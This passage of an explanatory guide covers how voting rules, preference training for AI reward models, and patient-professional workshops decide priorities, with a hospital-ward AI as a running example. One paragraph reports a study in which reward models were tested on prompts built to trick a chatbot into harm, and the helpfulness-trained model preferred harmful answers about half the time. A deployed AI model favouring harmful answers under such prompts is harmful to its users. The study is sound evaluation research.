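Pooling suits an organiser who wants to know what most respondents think, but the result depends on who was easiest to recruit. In the children's emergency care exercise, pooling would have let the professionals decide most of the list. Equal weighting makes more sense if the organiser wants each standpoint to count equally. However, a few unusual replies can change a small group's result, and people have a reason to lie about which group they belong to. In this example, a professional who ticked "carer" would have five times the influence.

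### Splitting and merging items

Five people rank two questions about the hospital ward's AI system. Question A is when the system should tell a confused patient a painful truth, and question B is when it should call a nurse. Three people prefer A and two prefer B, so A wins.

Suppose the organisers also list a near-copy of B, about when the system should fetch a staff member, and everyone ranks it just below B. With three items, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

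| Question | From the three who prefer A | From the two who prefer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Copy of B | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B now wins, though none of the five people's preferences have changed. B's two supporters can rank the copy between B and A, which puts A two places below B, while A's supporters still rank B only one place below A.

Duplicates can have the opposite effect in the interim survey, where people may pick only ten questions. They split the vote, which may keep both B and its copy off the shortlist. Whoever merges the submissions therefore affects the result, in a direction that depends on the type of vote. The James Lind Alliance asks for a workshop list without duplicates. It also warns that participants may suggest merging questions to make room for more topics in the Top 10, and tells steering groups to agree a policy on this beforehand.

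An organiser can test for the problem in a few minutes with a spreadsheet by removing one of each pair of similar items, counting again and checking whether the top of the list changes. If it does, the organiser should note this in the published list.

Lists of principles for AI systems have a similar weakness. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares ways to pick a short set of principles that explains people's recorded choices between answers. Picking the principles with the best individual scores tended to produce near-duplicates. These lists were less varied and less informative than lists of principles chosen to work together, but they predicted people's choices about as well, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the repetition.

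### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can have every property one might want. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule has to produce a consistent overall ranking whatever rankings people submit. Arrow showed that it can't always meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking does too.
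- The overall order of two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on where they put a third.
- No one person's ranking decides the result regardless of what everyone else wants.

A Borda count breaks the condition about third options. In the ward example, adding the copy changed the order of A and B in the combined ranking, even though nobody had changed their view of A and B.

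Deciding each pair by majority vote avoids that problem but can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three relatives rank what the system should do when a confused woman asks for her dead husband. One ranks telling the truth first, changing the subject second and calling a nurse third. Another ranks changing the subject first, calling a nurse second and telling the truth third. The third ranks calling a nurse first, telling the truth second and changing the subject third. Two of the three prefer telling the truth to changing the subject, two prefer changing the subject to calling a nurse, and two prefer calling a nurse to telling the truth. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking is consistent with all of them.

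Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet a few basic fairness conditions for every possible set of rankings. This doesn't mean that every collective ranking is arbitrary, though people sometimes read it that way. In many real votes, one option beats each of the others head to head, and most sensible rules choose it. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, or to rules that use how strongly people feel, although those rules need some way to compare strength of feeling between people.

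The condition about third options can also be disputed. A nurse who ranks A first and B 20th probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other, but a rule that meets the condition has to ignore this. The economist Eric Maskin has argued for this reason that the condition is stricter than it needs to be. An organiser should still choose a rule and tell participants which weakness it has.

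### Preference training as a vote

When a developer trains a reward model on people's choices between answers, the model receives the request and the answers but usually no information about who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call missing details such as the chooser's income, religion or reason for choosing "hidden context". They proved that when these details are missing, ordinary preference training with enough data ranks answers by Borda count, here meaning each answer's average chance of winning a comparison against the other answers.

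The reason lies in how training fits the scores. As Halpern and colleagues set out, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted share of wins equal to its actual share:

actual share of wins for answer y = average over the other answers z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

The right-hand side increases with the score r(y), so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score, regardless of why it wins.

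Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gains 1.2 units per user on average, but leaving it out wins 80% of the comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

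This doesn't always happen. The Borda order matches the order of average benefit if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every answer. The two orders differ when an answer matters a lot to a few people, as the grant does. Training can also get the order wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, because a choice doesn't show how much the person cared.

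They also tested what happens when raters are given different instructions. In half the comparisons in a public dataset, raters picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half they picked the less harmful one. The team trained reward models on each half and on both together, then showed them pairs of answers to prompts written to trick a chatbot into doing harm. The model trained on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer for 4% of the prompts, the one trained on helpfulness for 52%, and the one trained on both for 25%. The team then had a model learn a range of possible scores for each answer and judged the answer by the bottom of its range, which in effect gives extra weight to objections. That cut the figure from 25% to 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary requests fell only from 68% to 66%.

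Because training behaves like a Borda count, it also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who wants A to win and sees B as its main rival can rank B below every other option, even if they quite like it. The same tactic works in an interim survey where people rank their choices, since they can leave out a rival question without penalty.

Real training only approximates the theorem. The theorem gives each answer its own score, but a real reward model computes all its scores with the same parameters, so changing one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, in a simplified model of this kind, training can score an answer above one that every rater preferred to it. Some developers also replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This changes the rule to one that counts each answer's head-to-head wins and treats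 a 51% majority the same as a 99% one.

Copies cause problems here too. A language model often phrases one answer in many ways, so the comparisons may contain ten versions of one reply and only one of another. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) showed that adding near-duplicates can substantially change the scores that standard training produces. Its remedy is to give an answer less weight when many similar ones are present. Someone then has to define "similar", and replacing "dad" with "father" may matter less than adding "not", though each changes only one word.

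### How much average benefit training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much benefit users could lose. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit a model could have given its users to the average benefit it does give them. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that users might get only half of the possible benefit.

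The result depends on a number, β, that describes how reliably people choose what benefits them more. At β = 5, a person who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect one 99% of the time. If the difference is a tenth as large, she picks the better one 62% of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least this much for some population:

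(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 the bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average. The bound rises with β because a person who nearly always picks her favourite reveals little about how much she cares about it.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches this bound. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes. If one answer beats all the others, the model always gives it. With the three relatives' circular preferences, the model would tell the truth, change the subject or call a nurse, each a third of the time. That may be the fairest way to treat the votes, but a family could reasonably object to chance deciding how the system speaks to their mother.

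For reinforcement learning from human feedback, Gölz and colleagues found that the worst case is at least about twice as bad when β is large. The loss can grow exponentially with β if the developer requires the trained model to stay close to the original, as developers normally do. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to give. Without that mismatch, and with a limit on extreme scores, the usual method comes within a constant factor of the best possible. The practical lesson is to have people compare answers the model would actually produce. That is in tension with the earlier finding that a model's own answers can be too alike for people to express what they want.

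All these bounds describe worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. Averages can also hide a badly served group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) showed that a single model can meet the best possible bound in every group, even if the groups overlap, provided the developer names the groups beforehand and the model knows which ones a user belongs to. The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

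The method works by giving different people different answers. An AI system on a hospital ward could reasonably answer a patient and a nurse differently, and it would usually be clear which of them was using it. A general chatbot would have to ask users about their religion or income, or infer them, and many people would object to either.

More informative questions would reduce the loss for everyone. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary, asking each person for two comparisons, or for the best of three answers, can reveal much more than asking for one comparison. An organiser could easily make either change.

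### Rules that keep minorities visible

A minority's concern can be dropped before anyone votes. A stillbirth partnership shortened its list by favouring questions that more than one group had raised. A dementia partnership removed questions that only one or two people had sent in, but first asked a charity's helpline team to look for any that mattered to marginalised groups. After that stage, an organiser has at least three ways to stop the largest group from filling the list.

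#### Separate lists for each group

A partnership on type 2 diabetes received more than 1,500 replies to an interim survey of 114 questions. The priorities of patients and professionals differed so much that the steering group decided not to combine them. It took the leading questions from each group's list, which gave 23, and added one that Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents had ranked in their top ten. A partnership on adult social work took the separate Top 10s of three groups to its workshop. The lists overlapped, so this came to 21 questions rather than 30.

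This is the easiest rule to explain, and anyone can see which questions belong to which group. But it postpones the decision, since the workshop must still produce one list, and it helps only the groups that the organisers thought to count. It suits early work on a specification for a particular setting, such as the hospital ward, where the main groups are known and the developer needs to see where they disagree.

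#### Group-informed consensus

Polis is an online platform where people post short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. It finds groups from the votes alone (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). The software places people on a two-dimensional map so that those who vote alike are close together, then divides the map into two to five groups, using whichever number separates them best. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

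The platform then scores each statement by estimating the share of each group that agrees and multiplying the shares together:

group-informed consensus = P₁ × P₂ × …, where P = (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2) in each group

The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing an extreme score. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 95% of the large group and 30% of the small one agree with a statement, it has 88.5% support overall but scores only about 0.29. A statement that 75% of each group supports scores about 0.56.

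The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the measure as protection against the tyranny of the majority, because one small group united against a statement can keep its score low. The same page warns that scores can vary a lot with how the software draws the groups. The software groups people who vote alike, so night nurses who agree with everyone else on most statements won't show up as a group, and their one serious objection will be lost in a larger group. The score also depends on the number of groups. If 80% of every group agrees, the score is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so nobody should compare scores between exercises without checking how many groups each had.

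Anthropic's public constitution project used this measure to choose principles for a chatbot. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), participants submitted 275 statements, and the organisers took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 different ideas. The lowest score among those chosen was 0.723. With two groups, a statement reaches that score if 85% of each group agrees.

The rule suits defaults that apply to everyone who uses a system, especially if people can't easily switch to another. It is less suited to protecting a minority's needs, because a small group can block a statement but can't get one adopted. It also removes contested questions, which may be the ones where a developer most needs guidance.

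#### Proportional selection

Proportional rules choose a set of statements that gives each sizeable group some of what it wants. One standard requirement is justified representation. Suppose n people vote and the organisers will choose k statements. If at least n/k people all agree with the same statement, the chosen set must include a statement that at least one of those people agrees with.

For example, 100 people vote on which ten statements to adopt. Sixty agree with the same ten statements about accuracy, 30 agree only with statements about privacy, and ten agree only with statements about religion. The ten most popular statements would all be about accuracy. Justified representation requires at least one statement about privacy and one about religion, because each group has at least 100/10 = 10 members. Stricter versions would require three about privacy.

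*Generative Social Choice* (2023) applies a version of this idea to long written opinions. A language model predicts how much each participant would agree with a new statement, and writes statements intended to appeal to particular groups of participants. This can find common ground that no participant put into words, but people should vote on the results, since the model only predicts their agreement.

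Few people will vote on hundreds of statements. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) proved that fixing in advance which statements people see would require an impractical amount of voting. Their alternative shows each new participant the statements that look promising from earlier votes. It achieved fair representation even when people voted on only a small fraction of the list.

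Proportional selection works well for choosing which situations a developer should resolve or which cases testers should try, because one list can include different groups' concerns without conflict. It is risky for choosing the model's instructions, which can contradict each other. One group's statement might require the model to comfort grieving users with scripture, and another's might forbid it to mention religion. Letting people vote against statements would expose such conflicts. *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* (2025) points out that platforms usually just subtract the votes against from the votes for, which does not guarantee proportional representation, and calls for rules that do.

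#### Choosing a rule before the vote

A plain Borda count is still reasonable for ranking unsettled questions if the developer can work on several of them and the organisers want a list that most people can accept. Whatever the rule, the organisers should publish it before the interim survey opens, along with the group weights and the policy on duplicates, because anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the votes can choose the winner. They should also release the votes by group, with names removed, so that others can count them in different ways.

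## Running the joint workshop and limiting professional influence

A counting rule, even one published in advance, doesn't control how people arrive at their rankings. In the interim survey, people judge the questions by what they already know, but at the final workshop they hear from people with different experience and can change their minds. The final list doesn't show whether a patient moved a question down because a nurse told her something new or because the nurse sounded certain and she didn't want to argue.

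### How the day runs

The James Lind Alliance uses an adapted form of nominal group technique. In the standard version, group members first think about a problem alone and then take turns presenting their ideas. The group discusses the ideas, each member independently votes on or ranks them, and a facilitator adds up the results. Taking turns keeps a confident speaker from dominating, and the independent vote lets a quiet member disagree with everyone without having to say so.

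*Research priorities for children's cancer* (Aldiss, Hollis and colleagues, 2023) describes how a British partnership adapted this in November 2022, when 25 participants chose ten questions from 23. Everyone ranked the questions alone before the workshop. Each participant then joined one of three small groups, which mixed professionals, relatives and young adults who had survived childhood cancer, and told the group their three highest-ranked and three lowest-ranked questions. The groups ranked the questions in the usual two rounds, with new groups for the second, and then the whole room agreed the Top 10.

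The groups ordered the questions together, so this version lacks the independent vote that ends the standard one. Someone who gives way in the discussion cannot later record a different view in private. Changing who is in each group partly makes up for this. Duley (2019), in *Consensus development for tackling technical and emotive challenges*, describes a preterm birth partnership in which people who had failed to persuade their morning group returned after lunch with better arguments.

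Three James Lind Alliance (JLA) advisers facilitate the workshop. They are supposed to stay neutral and draw out people who are less used to speaking in meetings. The JLA recommends 12 to 30 participants and gives everyone a summary of the others' declared interests. Each question is on a card, and the back may show how patients, carers and clinicians each ranked it in the interim survey. The JLA accepts that different people on a different day might produce a different list.

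Most of the ranking at the children's cancer workshop took place in the small groups. After the second round, all three groups had the same questions in the first five places. In the closing discussion, two young adults asked to include a question about chronic fatigue and pain after treatment in the top ten. They said these effects had had a huge impact on their lives and that they had struggled to get recognition and support. The participants voted to move the question from 11th to tenth. Fifteen of the 25 participants were professionals, so if everyone voted, at least three professionals must have supported the change.

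Participants also came to prefer questions that could help as many children as possible, although most had started with questions that reflected their own experience or work. They judged a question about Hickman lines, the tubes through which many children receive treatment, too specific. This preference is generous, but it favours the broad questions that funders find hard to use.

### A trial with and without patients

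The best evidence on what patients change when they help set priorities comes from a trial about improving health services rather than research. *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014) reports the trial, which took place in a region of Quebec with 145,000 inhabitants. The regional health authority had told its six local health centres to choose priorities for chronic disease care, and it wrote the choices into the centres' accountability contracts, so the participants had a real decision to make.

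Participants chose from 37 quality indicators, such as whether patients could get a timely appointment. The team had started with 1,489 indicators from published work, and five experts had rated the eligible ones partly on whether existing information systems could measure them. Nine patients and 11 professionals then checked whether the list covered what mattered. The team added two indicators in response to their comments, but the list still came mainly from professionals.

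The trial had 172 participants, 83 of them patients and 89 professionals. All the patients first attended a one-day meeting in their own community, where they described their care, learned about local services and individually voted for five indicators. The team then randomly assigned three communities to set priorities with patients and three to have professionals set them alone.

In the first three communities, the professionals saw how the patients had voted. They then spent two days with five or six of those patients, using nominal group technique to agree on priorities. In the other three, the professionals deliberated for two days with a similar technique and the same moderators, but without patients present and without seeing how the patients had voted.

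#### What "41%" means

Participants each picked five indicators at the start and again at the end. The team ranked the indicators by the share of patients who picked them and by the share of professionals who did, and compared the two orders with Spearman's correlation. If there are no ties, the formula is:

r = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d₃₇²) / (37 × (37² − 1))

Each d is the difference between the rank patients gave an indicator and the rank professionals gave it. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

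| How the community set priorities | Agreement before | Agreement after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patients | 0.27 | 0.69 | +0.42 |
| Professionals alone | 0.18 | 0.19 | +0.01 |

Boivin and colleagues report that involving patients increased agreement by 41%. That figure is the difference between the two changes in correlation, 0.42 − 0.01 = 0.41. It does not mean that 41% more people agreed, or that agreement was 41% higher than before. The rise from 0.27 to 0.69 is an increase of more than 150%, though percentages of a correlation are not very meaningful. In terms of ranks, if we ignore ties, the typical gap between an indicator's two places fell from about 13 to about 8.

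The plausible range for the effect is wide, from 0.12 to 0.58. The team also reports a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would be very unlikely if involving patients had no effect. That p-value relies on further statistical assumptions. There are only 20 ways to divide six communities into two sets of three, so a test that simply compared whole communities could never give a p-value below 0.05. The effect looks real, but its size could be quite different elsewhere, particularly in big cities where the participants don't know each other.

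#### Both sides moved

At the start, patients cared more than professionals about access to primary care, respect and empathy, consultation time and treatment costs. In the communities that included patients, professionals came to give more priority to timely appointments and less to collaboration between health organisations, which few patients had supported. Patients came to give more priority to support for looking after their own health, which professionals favoured, and less to respect and empathy, which few professionals had chosen.

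Where professionals worked alone, none of them included timely appointments in their final priorities, although these were the patients' second most important concern. Their lists put more weight on reducing emergency visits and on the technical quality of care for single diseases.

Involving patients cost an average of $9,427 per community. It raised the cost of the exercise by 17% and the time needed to reach agreement by 10%. Professionals who worked with patients were just as willing to use the resulting priorities as those who worked without patients. The trial did not test whether care improved.

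The professionals in the first three communities both saw the patients' votes and met patients, so the trial can't separate the two effects. A written summary of the votes might have achieved much of the change for less money. A future trial could test this by adding a set of communities where professionals receive the summary but deliberate alone.

#### The 17 patients in the room

Only 17 of the 83 patients took part in the two-day meetings. The team drew them at random within groups to balance age, sex, health and social circumstances, but the result was uneven. Twelve of the 83 had only primary schooling. A proportionate draw would have included two or three of them, but none was among the 17. Ten of the 17 (59%) had been to college or university, compared with 42% of all the patients who gave their education. The 17 were also somewhat healthier, as 41% had two or more chronic conditions,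 compared with 55% of all the patients.

Boivin and colleagues say the trial shows that organisers can involve vulnerable patients from disadvantaged groups. This is a fair claim about the one-day meetings. It is less convincing for the deliberation, because no patients with little schooling took part in that stage, where they would have found it hardest to hold their own.

### Learning or capture?

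Agreement between patients and professionals is an imperfect measure of success, because the correlation would have risen to 1 if the patients in Quebec had simply copied the professionals' choices. The professionals moved towards timely appointments, which shows that this did not happen, but it is less clear why the patients gave less priority to respect and empathy. They may have learned that a health centre can do more about appointments than about manners. They may also have been embarrassed to ask a room of doctors and nurses for more respect.

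An organiser can at least measure who moved. For a question on which the groups began far apart and ended closer together:

patients' share of the movement = change among patients / (change among patients + change among professionals)

Suppose 50% of patients and 10% of professionals choose respect and empathy before a workshop, and 15% of each group choose it afterwards. Patients have moved by 35 percentage points and professionals by 5, so patients account for 35/40, or about 88%, of the total movement. If patients moved this much more than professionals on most of the disputed questions, the organiser should look for professional capture. The pattern would not prove capture, because patients might have had more to learn.

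Other evidence would help to distinguish learning from deference:

| What the organiser collects | What learning would look like | What deference would look like |
|---|---|---|
| A private ballot straight after the workshop | Patients support what they agreed to in the room | Their ballots differ from it |
| Another private ballot a month later | The new choices last | Many patients return to their first choices |
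| Patients' reasons for changing | They name a fact or an experience that was new to them | They mention that others knew better, or that objecting felt awkward |
| Votes by patients who get the same information without meeting professionals | They change in the same direction | They mostly keep their first choices |

None of these is decisive alone. People forget what they have learned, and they can't always tell why they changed their minds. Deferring to someone who knows more may also be sensible, as when a patient believes a pharmacist about a drug interaction, but it is less so when the subject is how it feels to be ignored. The Quebec trial measured convergence in participants' own choices as well as in the list each group agreed on, which is some evidence that participants weren't just being polite.

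### Who persuades whom

In the preterm birth study, observers recorded 12 steering group meetings and the final workshop, which cut 30 questions to 15. They sorted attempts to persuade into those that used information, evidence or reasoning and those that relied on something else, such as authority or what the speaker's own group does. At the workshop, professionals used information, evidence or reasoning in 33 of 50 attempts, and people affected by preterm birth did so in 15 of 38. Attempts that used them were more likely to succeed.

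The counts are small, and many could have come from one talkative person. The categories are also biased towards a professional way of speaking. Under this scheme, someone who began "in my charity, we do it this way" counted as applying peer pressure, though she may have been reporting what hundreds of families had told her.

Some participants were clearly persuaded by learning new facts. One small group decided not to prioritise a question about preventing infection in preterm babies because they assumed it was only about hygiene. They changed their minds when someone explained that infection is also associated with brain injury.

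Other changes are more doubtful. Four of the public's ten highest-ranked questions did not make the final 15. A question about stress, trauma and physical workload came third out of 104 in the public vote but 19th at the workshop. Some participants doubted that it was a research question, because stress and workload have no conventional treatment. The diabetes partnership had rejected patients' suggestions on similar grounds. But people with experience of preterm birth also argued against the question. One of them, who had been pregnant five times, said, "Having had an extremely stressful time, I still put it further down."

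The other three lost their places because participants thought a broad question about preventing preterm birth already covered them. One was about preventing it in women expecting twins or triplets. Participants also tended to treat physical conditions as more serious than psychological ones, and they combined a question on emotional support for parents with one on bonding with the baby, although some service users objected. The study shows that a workshop can discard a widely held concern in a few hours, for reasons that the people who voted for it never get to answer, though Duley doesn't claim that professionals took over.

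Facilitators also affected this, because they often restated a participant's point as a reasoned argument, which the group was then likely to accept. That helps a parent who puts a good point badly, but the restatement may leave something out. Facilitators should ask the speaker whether the restatement is accurate.

#### Thirty interviews from the Dutch arthritis partnership

For *Recommendations from a James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, Jongsma, van Seventer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 30 people who had taken part in the Dutch partnership on juvenile arthritis. Most felt respected and free to disagree. A few expected the usual hierarchy between doctors and patients to affect the discussion and found it difficult to contest a clinician's view. Interviewees thought that people who spoke well had more influence, and a few complained that clinicians had pushed questions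 that suited their professional interests. One clinician admitted having wanted to put forward their own research topics.

The same clinician described a small group at the final workshop that had already agreed on a top ten. Someone asked a girl with arthritis what she thought, and the group then changed the whole list without anyone objecting. Professionals plainly didn't control this decision, but one patient's opinion isn't necessarily a better guide than the list it replaced. The others may have felt unable to argue with her, just as patients can feel unable to argue with professionals.

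Only six of the 30 interviewees had attended the final workshop, and only 43 of the 303 survey respondents were willing to be contacted by the researchers. People who had felt ignored were probably less likely to volunteer. Three of the four authors had also co-written the partnership's protocol. The criticisms are therefore more informative than the praise, since they came from people who mostly liked the project. They also match Madden and Morley's report that some patients and carers at the pressure ulcer workshop felt certain professionals weren't listening.

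All of this can happen without bad intentions. *Six 'biases' against patients and carers in evidence-based medicine* (Greenhalgh, Snow and colleagues, 2015) similarly argues that, in medicine generally, unequal power can silence patients even when clinicians are committed to listening to them.

### A separate workshop for children

The children's cancer partnership held a separate meeting for children nine days before the adults met. Eight children aged 8 to 16, three of them siblings of a child with cancer, spent four hours in a London community centre (Aldiss, Hart-Spencer and colleagues, 2023, *What matters to you?*). Any parents who stayed waited in another room.

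The organisers had sorted 31 questions, most of them based on a survey of 71 children and young people, into seven envelopes by topic. The children chose the envelopes that mattered to them and laid the questions on green, amber or red tablecloths according to importance. They could also add missing questions. Each child then had three stickers to vote with, and the group discussed the results and agreed a top five.

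Three of the five were questions the children added on the day, about preventing cancer, getting treatment closer to home and speeding up diagnosis. None of these could have been chosen if the organisers had only asked the children to rank the prepared list. The children's first choice, how to make being in hospital a better experience, was in an envelope nobody had opened. The facilitators showed them the question after the subject came up in conversation.

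At the adults' workshop, the small groups made a first ranking of the question cards and then learned which questions the children had chosen. They moved those cards up.

| Children's top five | Place in the joint list |
|---|---|
| 1. A better experience in hospital | 6 |
| 2. Preventing cancer | 2 |
| 3. Treatment closer to home | 9 |
| 4. Faster diagnosis | 4 |
| 5. Help with worries | 11 |

Aldiss and colleagues say that all five of the children's choices are reflected in the Top 10. This is true only if a broader question about support, ranked third, counts as covering the fifth. Participants thought it covered emotional support, but it also asks about practical and financial help, so a funder could respond to it without doing anything for frightened children.

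The two questions that ranked highest had also come from the adults' own survey, while the two that came only from the children finished sixth and ninth. Sixth place for the children's first choice could mean that the adults discounted it, but it could equally mean that they had good reasons to put survival and relapse first. Without the children's workshop, the question would not have been on the list. Organisers should photograph each group's cards just before it sees the children's choices and publish the order, so that readers can see how much those choices changed it. Sixth place also needn't mean neglect, since funders have committed to addressing all 23 questions, according to Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*.

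### When professionals set patients' topics aside

A fair workshop can still produce topics that professionals don't want to take up. Groot, Haveman and colleagues (2022), in *What Patients Prioritize for Research to Improve Their Lives*, followed this problem over eight years in the Netherlands. They drew on 18 smaller studies with 404 patients, including people with chronic illnesses, psychiatric problems and learning disabilities. They identified four main topics from the interviews, checked them with patients who worked on the project, and discussed the results with 367 professionals, managers, officials and funders. The study was not a JLA exercise, and nobody voted on a ranked list.

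- Abuse and misuse of power by carers or relatives. Many professionals found this too far from their own work, and asked who was responsible for it and where to start.
- Meaningful participation, such as a steady job or being useful to someone. Officials welcomed this, because national policy already favoured participation.
- Help from technology and animals. The team got money for one small project on assistive technology, but found no funder for research on assistance dogs.
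- Support from other patients. This became popular in social work but remained rare in hospitals and general practice.

Topics that fitted existing policies and budgets did best. Groot and colleagues call the general pattern dismissal, which seems right for abuse but is less clear for assistance dogs, because a funder may turn down a proposal for ordinary reasons. The researchers were also open advocates for patients, and one of them has an assistance dog, so another team might have chosen a different set of four topics.

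Although no interview guide asked about abuse, patients brought it up, often after an interviewer with similar experience had introduced herself, and usually once the recorder was off. Someone who depends on a carer is unlikely to raise abuse at a workshop table with six professionals, and fair facilitation can't get a topic onto the list if nobody mentions it.

### Safeguards worth paying for

The easiest safeguard is a private ballot before and after the discussion. JLA participants already rank the questions alone beforehand, so the organisers would only have to collect those rankings and repeat the exercise at the end. Participants could still agree the official list together. If the patients' private ballots differed sharply from that list, the organisers would publish both.

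Separate sessions for patients cost more but achieve more, because patients can find out that others share a concern before a professional calls it unusual, and can practise explaining it. The patients in Quebec had a full day for this. Such a session should come early enough for patients to add questions, as the children's did, because preparing people to discuss a list they didn't help write achieves less. Each group may, however, arrive at the joint meeting with a fixed position and bargain. Patients who attend only a separate session also can't defend their choices at the joint meeting, so someone they trust should present their reasons there.

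Experts can answer questions without voting. The explanation about infection and brain injury would have been just as useful from someone with no vote. JLA partnerships already include some people without giving them a vote, and Hudson and colleagues had six observers from research funders on their steering group. In most health exercises, though, taking the vote away from nurses and doctors would be a mistake because they have unanswered questions of their own, and it makes more sense to limit their number. The children's cancer workshop had fifteen professionals and ten others, which is hard to justify in an exercise meant to put children and families first.

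Organisers should also plan for a slow start. In the preterm birth workshop, participants said little for the first 15 minutes except in reply to the facilitator, and newly arrived service users were the most hesitant. Steering group members, who knew the process well, often answered newcomers' questions before the facilitators could. A short practice round on an unimportant topic would let newcomers get used to speaking before their silence puts them at a disadvantage. Jongsma and colleagues suggest training less experienced speakers and asking people to make clear whether they are speaking from their own experience or for a group. Jongsma and Milota (2022) likewise argue in *Establishing a multistakeholder research agenda* that partnerships need specific plans for sustaining dialogue if they want to maintain trust and equal inclusion.

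Finally, organisers who release the survey votes by group should also show how the workshop changed the rankings. This makes capture much easier to spot, though it doesn't prevent it. A table could give each question's rank among patients, carers and professionals before the workshop, its final place, and the reason for any large change. Duley's account of the four lost questions is a good model. Jongsma and colleagues also recommend recording dissenting votes and opinions. Readers could then see disagreements that a Top 10 hides, and a funder could decide to support a question that patients had ranked second and the workshop had dropped.

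### Who plays the clinician in an AI exercise

Clinicians have two roles in a partnership. They are experts whom patients tend to believe, and they are also people with practical problems that research could solve. In an exercise on an AI system, different people may fill these roles. For the hospital ward's system, an organiser might assign them like this:

| Person | What they know | What they stand to gain or lose | Role in the workshop |
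|---|---|---|---|
| Former patient or relative | What confusion and correction feel like | How the system treats them or their family | Discusses and votes |
| Ward nurse | How confused patients react, and what happens at night | Workload and blame for mistakes | Discusses and votes |
| Developer's engineer | What the system can do | The employer's costs and sales | Answers questions, no vote |
| Hospital manager | Staffing, budgets and legal duties | Money and the hospital's reputation | Answers questions, no vote |
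| Independent AI researcher | Whether the engineer's answers are right | Possibly future work with developers | Checks answers, no vote |

The nurse is closest to the clinician in a partnership. The engineer has the clinician's authority but a different relationship with the people affected. A doctor who misleads patients can lose the right to practise, while an engineer's main duty is usually to an employer.

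For a general chatbot, the right professionals and other participants depend on the question. Ethicists and AI safety researchers know about risks that users may not see, but that does not entitle them to extra votes on how a chatbot should comfort someone.

Engineers influence the group most when they say that the system can't do something. Suppose relatives want the system to notice when a patient is becoming distressed and call a nurse. An engineer says it can't detect distress reliably, so the group moves the question down the list. Nobody else in the room can tell whether this is a permanent limit, a matter of cost, or something the next model will do easily. AI abilities change so fast that even an honest answer may be out of date before the developer acts on the list.

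Participants should therefore rank what they want first and hear about feasibility afterwards. If they move something down, the published list should show its original and new ranks and the engineer's reason. The developer can also write its answers a week before the workshop, so the independent researcher has time to check them.

### An AI system as mediator

An AI system could also do part of the facilitator's job. The best-known test of this is the "Habermas machine", which a team led by Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

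Each group member writes down an opinion. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and shows the group the statements that do best. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it in response.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many participants' views moved closer together afterwards. An analysis of the texts suggested that successful statements included dissenting opinions while still reflecting the majority view. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly whose participants broadly matched the UK population.

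A 56% preference is a modest lead. The human mediators were ordinary participants given the task, not trained facilitators like the JLA's advisers, and the same team ran the replication. The system also wrote statements rather than ranking priorities, so a partnership couldn't use it unchanged to choose a Top 10.

A more basic criticism is that the participants did not talk to one another. Habermas thought people should justify their views to each other and respond to the reasons they hear, but here they responded to a draft. Not meeting removes some of the pressure patients feel in a room with doctors, since nobody can interrupt or look impatient. But it also means a nurse can't hear a daughter describe her mother's distress and ask her what would have helped.

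As in Quebec, convergence here is ambiguous, because a well-written compromise can win support either by being fair or by being vague enough for everyone to read their own view into it. "The system should be honest but compassionate" would have the same fault as the merged question about honesty and kindness. Organisers could test for this by asking participants, separately and in private, to use the agreed statement to choose the system's reply in three or four specific cases. If people who endorsed the same statement choose different replies, they agreed mostly on its wording.

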